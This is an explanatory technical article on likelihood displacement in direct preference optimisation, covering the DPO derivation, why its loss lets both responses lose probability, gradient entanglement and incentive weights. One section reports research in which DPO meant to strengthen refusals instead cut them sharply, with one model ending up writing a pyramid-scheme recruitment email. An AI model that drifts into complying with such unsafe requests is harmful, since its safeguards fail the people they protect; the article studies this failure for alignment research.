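# Likelihood displacement in direct preference optimisation and the anchored objectives designed to limit it

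## How direct preference optimisation works and what its loss leaves open

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or AI rater has judged one response better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then train the language model by trial and error to score well on it. DPO needs only one loss function and no sampling during training. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the best setting of PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm.

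The loss compares the two responses in relative terms, so the gap between them can widen while both become less likely. This is called likelihood displacement. Several later losses, including the anchored ones, tie each response's probability to a fixed level to limit it. The derivation of the original loss shows why it allows displacement.

### Responses and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and whatever it has already written. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these token probabilities:

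$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 make a response of probability 0.10. A hundred tokens at 0.8 each come to about two in ten billion, which is why practitioners work with logarithms, where the product becomes a sum. The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule by which a system picks its actions. Here it means the model's distribution over responses.

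Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. Its loss is $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, so each step raises the likelihood of the response in the data. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so others must fall, but SFT does not specify which. It also does not use the information that one response is worse than another. Developers usually run SFT first, on good examples of the task, and then freeze a copy of the resulting model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training starts from the same weights and measures changes in likelihood against this copy.

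A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing", and much of the literature says "chosen" and "rejected" instead. The pairs can come from two places, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set out: on-policy pairs are responses that developers sample from the model in training and then have raters label, while off-policy pairs come from an existing dataset, often the output of other models. In one of their experiments Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews from their own fine-tuned model, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening. For dialogue they used 170,000 conversations whose final responses came from an unknown model. There, having no SFT model that matched the data,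 they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, to bring the reference policy closer to the text it would have to score. (Even on-policy pairs grow stale if nobody resamples them, since the model moves away from the copy that produced them.)

It is hard to tell from the early evidence how much the difference affects quality. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained a summariser with a method closely related to DPO, once on 64,000 human judgements of other models' summaries (off-policy) and once on pairs sampled from its own model (on-policy). With a ranking model as judge, the off-policy version beat human-written summaries 82.9% of the time and the on-policy version 86.2%. But the same ranking model had chosen the winners in the on-policy pairs. When a separate reward model chose them, the figure was 82.4%, no better than off-policy. The off-policy run was less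 stable, with summaries that kept getting longer.

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the objective of RLHF. Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ scores how good a response is. The aim is a policy that earns a high score on average without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

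The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and because a policy trained to maximise reward alone may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

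This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normaliser, the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not involve $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. With $\beta=1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7; with $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies them by about 22,000.

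Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over all possible texts. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They then brought in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from the 1950s. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of rewards enters. Both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and in the subtraction it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences yields the DPO loss for one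 pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, defined as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the reference policy. The two policies are identical at the start of training, so every implicit reward is zero. A response's implicit reward is positive if it has become more likely since then and negative if it has become less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The loss depends only on this margin, starting at $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx0.693$ and falling towards zero as the margin grows.

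The margin measures change since the start of training, not which response is now more likely under the model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows this by rewriting DPO as a smooth version of a ranking loss. The target of that loss is the reference policy's log-ratio between the preferred and dispreferred responses, which is negative when the reference favours the dispreferred one. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.10, and training raises the first to 0.04 and leaves the second unchanged. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.223, but the model is still two and a half times as likely to produce the dispreferred response.

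### The gradient and the role of β

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The square brackets contain one term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response and another that lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred one. The factor in front scales both terms equally. It starts at $\beta/2$, rises towards $\beta$ for pairs that the implicit rewards rank incorrectly, and falls towards zero for pairs they already rank correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. Their description of the gradient as raising one likelihood and lowering the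 other is correct for the two terms taken separately, but it does not settle where the likelihoods end up, because both responses depend on the same parameters and each term changes both likelihoods.

A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference, so a larger departure is needed to reach the same loss. To bring the loss down to 0.223, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's must grow fourfold if $\beta=1$, sixteenfold if $\beta=0.5$ and about a millionfold if $\beta=0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries. Spread over a hundred tokens, a millionfold change amounts to about 15% per token.

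The loss also sets no limit on the difference in reward between the two responses. Each pair usually has one label, so the data look as though raters would always choose the preferred response, and under the Bradley–Terry model a preference is certain only if the difference in reward is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the dispreferred response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, developers stop training well before the policy reaches that point.

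### Three ways a margin can grow

Take one prompt and set $\beta=1$. The reference policy gives the preferred response probability 0.10, the dispreferred response 0.10, and all other responses together 0.80. Here are three policies that training might reach:

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Everything else | Implicit reward, preferred | Implicit reward, dispreferred | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
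| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | +0.693 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.916 | −2.303 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | +1.569 | +0.182 | 0.223 |

Under each of the three policies, the preferred response is four times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the margin is $\log 4\approx1.386$ and the loss is the same. The policies show the three ways a margin can grow. In A, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, which is what most people picture preference training doing. In B, both become less likely, but the dispreferred one falls faster, and in C, both become more likely, but the preferred one rises faster. A user of policy B would get the preferred response less than half as often as before training, and 95% of the time would get a response that no rater compared with any other.

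Every policy with this loss makes the preferred response four times as probable as the dispreferred one. If the dispreferred response has probability $t$, the preferred one has $4t$, and $t can be anything above zero and up to 0.2, where the two probabilities sum to one. Below $t=0.025$, both responses have become less probable than they were at the start. Above $t=0.10$, both have become more probable. Between these values, the preferred response has risen and the dispreferred one has fallen. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the general case in *C-3DPO*: there are two probabilities to learn, but reaching a given loss supplies only one equation. They point out that the two probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, but can shrink towards zero indefinitely with no change in the loss.

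*Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that if the changes in the pair's two probabilities add up to a negative number, probability has moved to responses outside the pair. In policy B, the pair's total probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so all other responses together gain 0.15. A smaller shift can happen even when the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. At $t=0.03$, the preferred response has risen to 0.12, but the pair's total has fallen by 0.05. The loss doesn't determine which outside responses gain probability, or whether they are any good.

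Changing the shape of the loss does not remove this freedom. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several rivals of DPO differ from it only in the function they apply to the margin $m$. DPO uses $\log(1+e^{-m})$. IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues devised to stop margins growing without limit, uses the squared error $(m-1)^2$. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge $\max(0,\,1-m)$, which is flat once the margin passes 1. Policies A, B and C all have a loss of 0.149 under the squared error and exactly zero under the hinge. IPO gives the margin a finite target, which stops the runaway growth, but its gradient vanishes at that target no matter how likely the two responses are. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raised the early objection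 that IPO holds the ratio of the two responses near the reference's ratio without holding either response near its own reference probability. SLiC is a partial exception because the version that Zhao and colleagues trained adds an SFT term, which raises the likelihood of a target response and so depends on more than the margin.

DPO is derived from an objective with a single best policy, but its loss can leave several policies tied when the comparisons don't cover every response. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so comparisons can fix implicit rewards only up to a shared constant. If the comparisons link all possible responses, the requirement that probabilities sum to one then fixes the constant, and one policy remains. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique best policy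 when the pairs can include every response the reference policy can produce, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a matching result for DPO. In the example, if we treat "everything else" as one more response and add a comparison that the preferred response wins against it, the loss on that extra pair is 0.384 for policy A, 1.378 for B and 0.099 for C, which breaks the tie.

Real datasets fall far short of such coverage. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) observe in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the data typically include only two responses per prompt, out of a practically endless number of possible ones. Comparisons on other prompts may help a little through the shared parameters, but the loss on a given pair is equally low anywhere along its line. Where a model ends up on that line therefore depends on how training moves it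 from its starting point. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, ran SFT and then DPO on the Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the margin grew as intended, but the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the dispreferred summaries fell.

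## What likelihood displacement is and when it does harm

In 2024 several groups noticed that DPO could lower the likelihood of both responses in a pair, as it did in the Reddit summary run of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. That October, Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement, defined it, and examined which other responses gained the lost probability. Whether displacement matters depends mostly on which responses those are.

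### The definition

Let $\pi_{\text{init}}$ be the model before preference training and $\pi_{\text{fin}}$ the model afterwards, and suppose that training has lowered the preference loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if the average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)$$

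For a single pair, the condition is $\log\pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w\mid x)<\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)$. Since DPO starts from the reference policy, this is the same as a negative implicit reward for the preferred response. Of the example policies A, B and C, only B meets this condition. The condition on the loss excludes runs that broke down and made everything less likely.

Displacement measured as an average over a dataset can differ from what happens in most of its pairs. If nine preferred responses each gain 1 in log-probability and a tenth loses 20, the average change is −1.1 and the dataset counts as displaced, even though nine of the ten pairs are not. Long responses have more influence on this average because their log-probabilities sum over more tokens and can change more.

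Other papers use the term differently. Pipano and colleagues use "probability displacement" for cases where both probabilities in a pair approach zero, which is a stronger condition. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) defines a weaker condition, "lazy likelihood displacement", for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. Under this definition, a correct answer counts as displaced even if its log-probability rises, provided the rise is below a small constant. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes displacement as leading to "unintentional unalignment", but the original definition does not require harm.

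Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the one that lost it, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite. Displacement towards responses that are only slightly worse fits neither term. Comparing the preferred responses' probabilities before and after training shows whether displacement has occurred. Determining whether it is benign or catastrophic also requires finding out what the model now produces instead and judging how good it is, and the preference data do not contain that judgement.

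### A training run in numbers

Sasaki and Sato (2026) recorded a clear case of likelihood displacement in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, a study of which parameters DPO changes. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probabilities below are averages over those pairs.

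| Responses | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Dispreferred | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Gap between them | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

Between the first and last columns, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61.1 and that of the dispreferred responses by 178.0. A drop of 61.1 makes a response about $10^{26}$ times less likely. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more training than usual (Razin and colleagues ran one pass in their larger experiments), but more than half of the drop for preferred responses had happened by epoch 100. Sasaki and Sato did not examine which responses became more likely, so we don't know whether this displacement was benign.

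The GPT-2 run helps to distinguish displacement from three other things that can look like it. One is a failure to rank the pair, where the model still gives the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one. Angelica Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen after DPO. Under displacement, however, Razin and colleagues point out that the preferred response is often the more likely of the two, and in the GPT-2 run it was more likely on average at every record. Ranking can also fail without displacement, if the preferred response gains probability but not enough to overtake the other.

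Likelihood displacement is a different problem from a small margin, which means that training has hardly separated the two responses. Here the gap grew elevenfold while the preferred responses became less likely. Displacement is measured by the change in likelihood during training, so a low likelihood alone is not a sign of it. At the first record, the average preferred response already had a probability of around $10^{-107}$, which is normal for a long text.

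The result also depends on when one measures. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, followed Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, through DPO training. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of the dispreferred responses fell throughout. When the preferred responses follow a curve like this, their log-probability drops below its peak well before it drops below its starting value.

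### One prompt and one token

To find out how little it takes to produce catastrophic displacement, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token responses. They took their prompts from the part of the Persona dataset about whether ends justify means. Persona contains statements that a model can agree or disagree with. One example is the question of whether the model would say that doing bad things is sometimes necessary to accomplish important goals.

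They first ran one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with labels such as No, Never or Maybe for statements that express the trait and Yes, Sure or Certainly for the others. Then they picked one prompt at random and trained on it with DPO for 100 steps, at $\beta=0.1$, to prefer one token over another. They repeated this ten times with different prompts for each of OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. To exclude unstable optimisation, they kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five per setting. They also repeated the experiment without SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

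The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over runs. A dagger marks settings where the tokens that Razin and colleagues list as gaining notable probability include some that differ in meaning from the preferred token.

| Model | Trained to prefer | DPO after SFT | DPO without SFT | IPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
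| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 † | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 † |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 † | 0.07 → 0.06 † |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 † | 0.46 → 0.36 † | 0.62 → 0.59 † |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 † | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 † |

Earlier papers blamed displacement on limited model capacity, multiple training examples or multi-token responses. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on one example with one-token responses has none of these problems, yet the probability of its preferred token still fell.

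The largest drop in the DPO columns after SFT is also the most harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03. A language model's vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with a capital, without one, and with a space in front. By step 100, two lower-case versions of "yes" had gained a combined 0.95 in probability, so the model still output the same answer in a different spelling.

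OLMo-1B behaved worse when trained to prefer No over Never. The prompts in these runs express the undesirable trait, so answering Yes endorses it. After five training steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, even though both answers in the training pair express disagreement. Yes was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept.

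The drop from 0.85 to 0.01 looks less dramatic in the step-by-step records. By step 25, the token that had gained the most probability in OLMo-1B was "no" with a space in front, up 0.90, and Yes had left the top three. Most of the probability No lost therefore seems to have gone to another spelling of no, after the model briefly leaned towards Yes. In Gemma-2B, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top gainers at step 5 in only a few of the ten runs, and by step 100 No was 0.84 higher than before DPO. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer Sure over Yes, likewise ended with Sure up by 0.86, although Maybe, No and Never were each among the top gainers at step 5 in one of the five runs. The formal definition compares only the start and end of training, so by that definition the Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B settings show no displacement.

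In the repeat without SFT, the preferred token's probability still fell in every setting, but a token of opposite meaning gained notable probability only in Gemma-2B. With IPO, the pattern for No over Never in OLMo-1B was almost unchanged, so a finite target for the margin did not prevent it. The experiment shows that training on a preference between two near-synonyms can, at least temporarily, raise the probability of their opposite, though whether a user would ever see the effect depends on when training stops.

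### Training a model to refuse

The second experiment is closer to what developers do. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. The researchers trained on 85% of the 435 prompts left after filtering and tested on the rest.

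The pairs were on-policy. For each prompt the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal beat a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, a separate reward model picked the winner. Since the models were fairly safe to begin with, over 70% of the prompts yielded two refusals. For most of the data, then, the label recorded which of two refusals a reward model liked better, and said nothing about whether to refuse. (Breaking the ties at random led to similar results.)

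After one epoch of DPO the models refused much less often:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Mean change in log-probability of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first wrote two short refusals with almost the same wording. After being trained to prefer one over the other, it wrote the email.

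The training was meant only to teach refusal, so a deliberate trade of caution for helpfulness cannot explain why refusals fell. More likely, DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in most pairs, the other refusal became less likely too, and much of the remaining probability was on compliant responses. This appears to have happened because the model's internal representations of the two responses were similar.

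The size of the drop depends partly on the set-up. To get strong but stable training, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates for each model and chose the largest that still lowered the loss over the epoch. A developer who used a lower rate might lose fewer refusals. Repeating the experiment with IPO also lowered the refusal rates, with mean falls of 73.4 and 65.9 in the preferred responses' log-probability, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's loss.

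The same experiment also shows that the fall in likelihood predicts harm poorly. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, refusal rates rose, as intended, but the preferred responses' log-probability still fell, by an average of 45.7 in Gemma-2B-IT and 27.7 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gemma's refusals rose despite the fall of 45.7, whereas Llama's dropped by more than half in another run, where the fall was 48.1. The averages cover different sets of pairs, so they aren't strictly comparable.

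### When displacement is harmless, and harm without displacement

Developers have used DPO successfully to make models better at following instructions in general, and Razin and colleagues concede that displacement "may often be benign in such settings", in which case it needs no remedy. They infer this from how the finished models perform. Nobody traced where the lost probability went in those models, and for long, open-ended responses it is hard to tell what kind of text became more likely. That is partly why both experiments use answers that are easy to sort, as yes or no, or as refusal or compliance.

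The inference is plausible, though. One prompt in UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose preference dataset, asks for instructions for making a crab bisque. There are countless good recipes, so if the preferred one becomes less likely, others can take its place. On a mathematics problem only a few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier reports that DPO worsened results on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. But having many acceptable answers doesn't guarantee safety, since there are also countless ways to word a refusal.

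How far the refusal result applies to current models is uncertain. The models in the two experiments all date from 2024 and have one to eight billion parameters, so they are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Later papers report falling preferred likelihoods in other settings, but mostly on even smaller models. Besides the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 runs, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both log-probabilities can fall in Pythia-410M while the separation between the responses improves. Pipano and colleagues studied displacement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, but for Reddit summaries. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the refusal experiment on a newer or larger model, so the strongest evidence of harm still comes from two models and a few hundred prompts.

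DPO can also have a bad outcome when the preferred response does not become less likely. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the question "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the five most likely correct answers as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as dispreferred, and left the model's single most likely answer out of both sets. DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the dispreferred ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. This does not count as displacement, because the preferred answers became more likely, but some of the probability still went to an answer that the training data did not mark as preferred.

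Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, gives a more practical example with a newer and larger model. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds an SFT term to keep the preferred responses likely. The term seems to have worked. The preferred responses' implicit reward stayed close to zero, and more than 96% of the margin came from pushing the dispreferred responses down. Yuan then tested three tasks over eight training runs. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing changed by only 0.55 points, and accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell by 3.5 points. The third task was to sort a query into one of five categories and reply with only the label, and accuracy there fell by 30 points.

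The training pairs contained no examples of that third task, and most of their preferred responses were long analytical answers, so this difference in format may partly explain the damage. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term and does not attribute the damage to any single part of the training. The study also does not cover refusals, where the worst known case of displacement occurred. Still, a developer who tracked only the likelihood of the preferred responses would have missed the damage.

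## How pushing one response down pulls the other with it

Every DPO update includes a term that raises the probability of the preferred response, yet in Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run the preferred responses became about $10^{26}$ times less likely. The term that lowers the dispreferred response causes this, because it also affects other text in two ways. First, the model uses the same weights to produce both responses, so changing them to make one response less likely usually changes the other as well. Second, the softmax turns the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens (its logits) into probabilities that sum to one, so when one token's logit falls, the probabilities of all the other tokens have to change too, by unequal amounts.

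### Shared parameters

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $g_l$ the same for the dispreferred response. Each gradient points in the direction in which that response's log-probability rises fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where the positive number $C$ combines the learning rate with the factor in front of the brackets in DPO's gradient. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the two changes:

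$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large and positive when the same parameter changes raise the log-probabilities of both responses, and zero when the two depend on unrelated changes. It appears in both lines, so the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin between the two log-probabilities, $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$. This is never negative, so a small step never narrows the margin, even if both log-probabilities fall.

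Three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | $g_w\cdot g_l$ is smaller than both $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$ |
| Both fall, the dispreferred further | $\|g_w\|^2 < g_w\cdot g_l < \|g_l\|^2$ |
| Both rise, the preferred further | $\|g_l\|^2 < g_w\cdot g_l < \|g_w\|^2$ |

Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$. The upward push on the preferred response adds $4C$ to its log-probability, but the downward push on the dispreferred response subtracts $5C$ from it, so the preferred response falls by $C$. The dispreferred response gains $5C$ and loses $9C$, so it falls by $4C$. The gap between them grows by $3C$, so the loss goes down as intended.

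To first order, DPO makes both responses less likely only if their gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response has the longer gradient. If the gradients have the same length, their dot product can't exceed the squared length of either, so DPO doesn't lower the preferred response. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred response often does have the longer gradient. One likely reason is that less probable tokens tend to have larger gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.99 for a token at 0.01. The dispreferred response's gradient can therefore grow as training makes that response less likely.

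Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses on held-out pairs. Under DPO, both log-probabilities fell, with the dispreferred response's falling further, and they tended to rise and fall together from step to step. The preferred response's log-probability rose under losses that include a separate term for raising it.

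Those curves fit the theory, but testing it properly requires comparing the gradients with the outcome. Yuan and colleagues attempted this with GPT-2 small, trained to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative". In others, both responses added the same words after the label, as in "Positive sentiment" or "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The likelihood of the preferred response rose only in the single-word dataset, and it fell further with the longer ending than with the shorter one. The similarity of the two responses' gradients followed the same order, from negative for single words to positive for the short ending and higher for the long one.

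In the test, the dot product correctly ranked the three datasets by how badly the preferred response fared, but the exact condition failed for both datasets with shared endings. Their measured gradients did not meet the condition for the preferred response's probability to fall, but it fell anyway. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each parameter separately.

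Real training also uses many pairs at once, so a response's log-probability depends on the gradients of every response in the batch. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared one step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. The single-pair step raised the log-probability of the preferred response and of a response similar in meaning, and lowered that of the dispreferred one. The whole-dataset step lowered the log-probability of many preferred responses. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiment showed that displacement can happen without other pairs, but other pairs can evidently add to it.

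Kim and colleagues also worked out that, if responses did not influence one another, a response would become more likely whenever it won a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts. A preferred response that appears in only one pair has won all its comparisons, and the model's prediction is always below 100%, so the response would become more likely at every step. In practice such responses become less likely, so the influence between responses is strong enough to reverse the update.

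### Incentive weights and the disentanglement band

DPO pushes the preferred response up exactly as hard as it pushes the dispreferred one down. Other losses need not. For any loss $\mathcal{L}$ that depends on the two log-probabilities, a training step moves the parameters in the direction $d_w\,g_w-d_l\,g_l$, with

$$d_w=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\pi(y_w\mid x)},\qquad d_l=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

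These two numbers are the loss's incentive weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues calculated them for about a dozen losses in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026). The model and the data determine the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$, so at any moment the choice of loss affects the update only through these weights.

With learning rate $\eta$, the two changes become

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\big(d_w\|g_w\|^2-d_l\,g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

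$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\big(d_w\,g_w\cdot g_l-d_l\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Suppose both weights and the dot product are positive. The preferred response holds steady or rises if the first line is at least zero, and the dispreferred one holds steady or falls if the second is at most zero. Solving each for the ratio of the weights gives

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

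Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. In the example with 4, 9 and 5, it runs from $5/4=1.25$ to $9/5=1.8$. Below 1.25 both responses fall, and above 1.8 both rise. DPO always weights the two responses equally, so its ratio is 1 and both fall. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because $\beta$ scales the two weights together. With a ratio of 1.5 (say $d_w=1.5$ and $d_l=1$), the preferred response would gain $\eta$ and the dispreferred one would lose $1.5\eta$.

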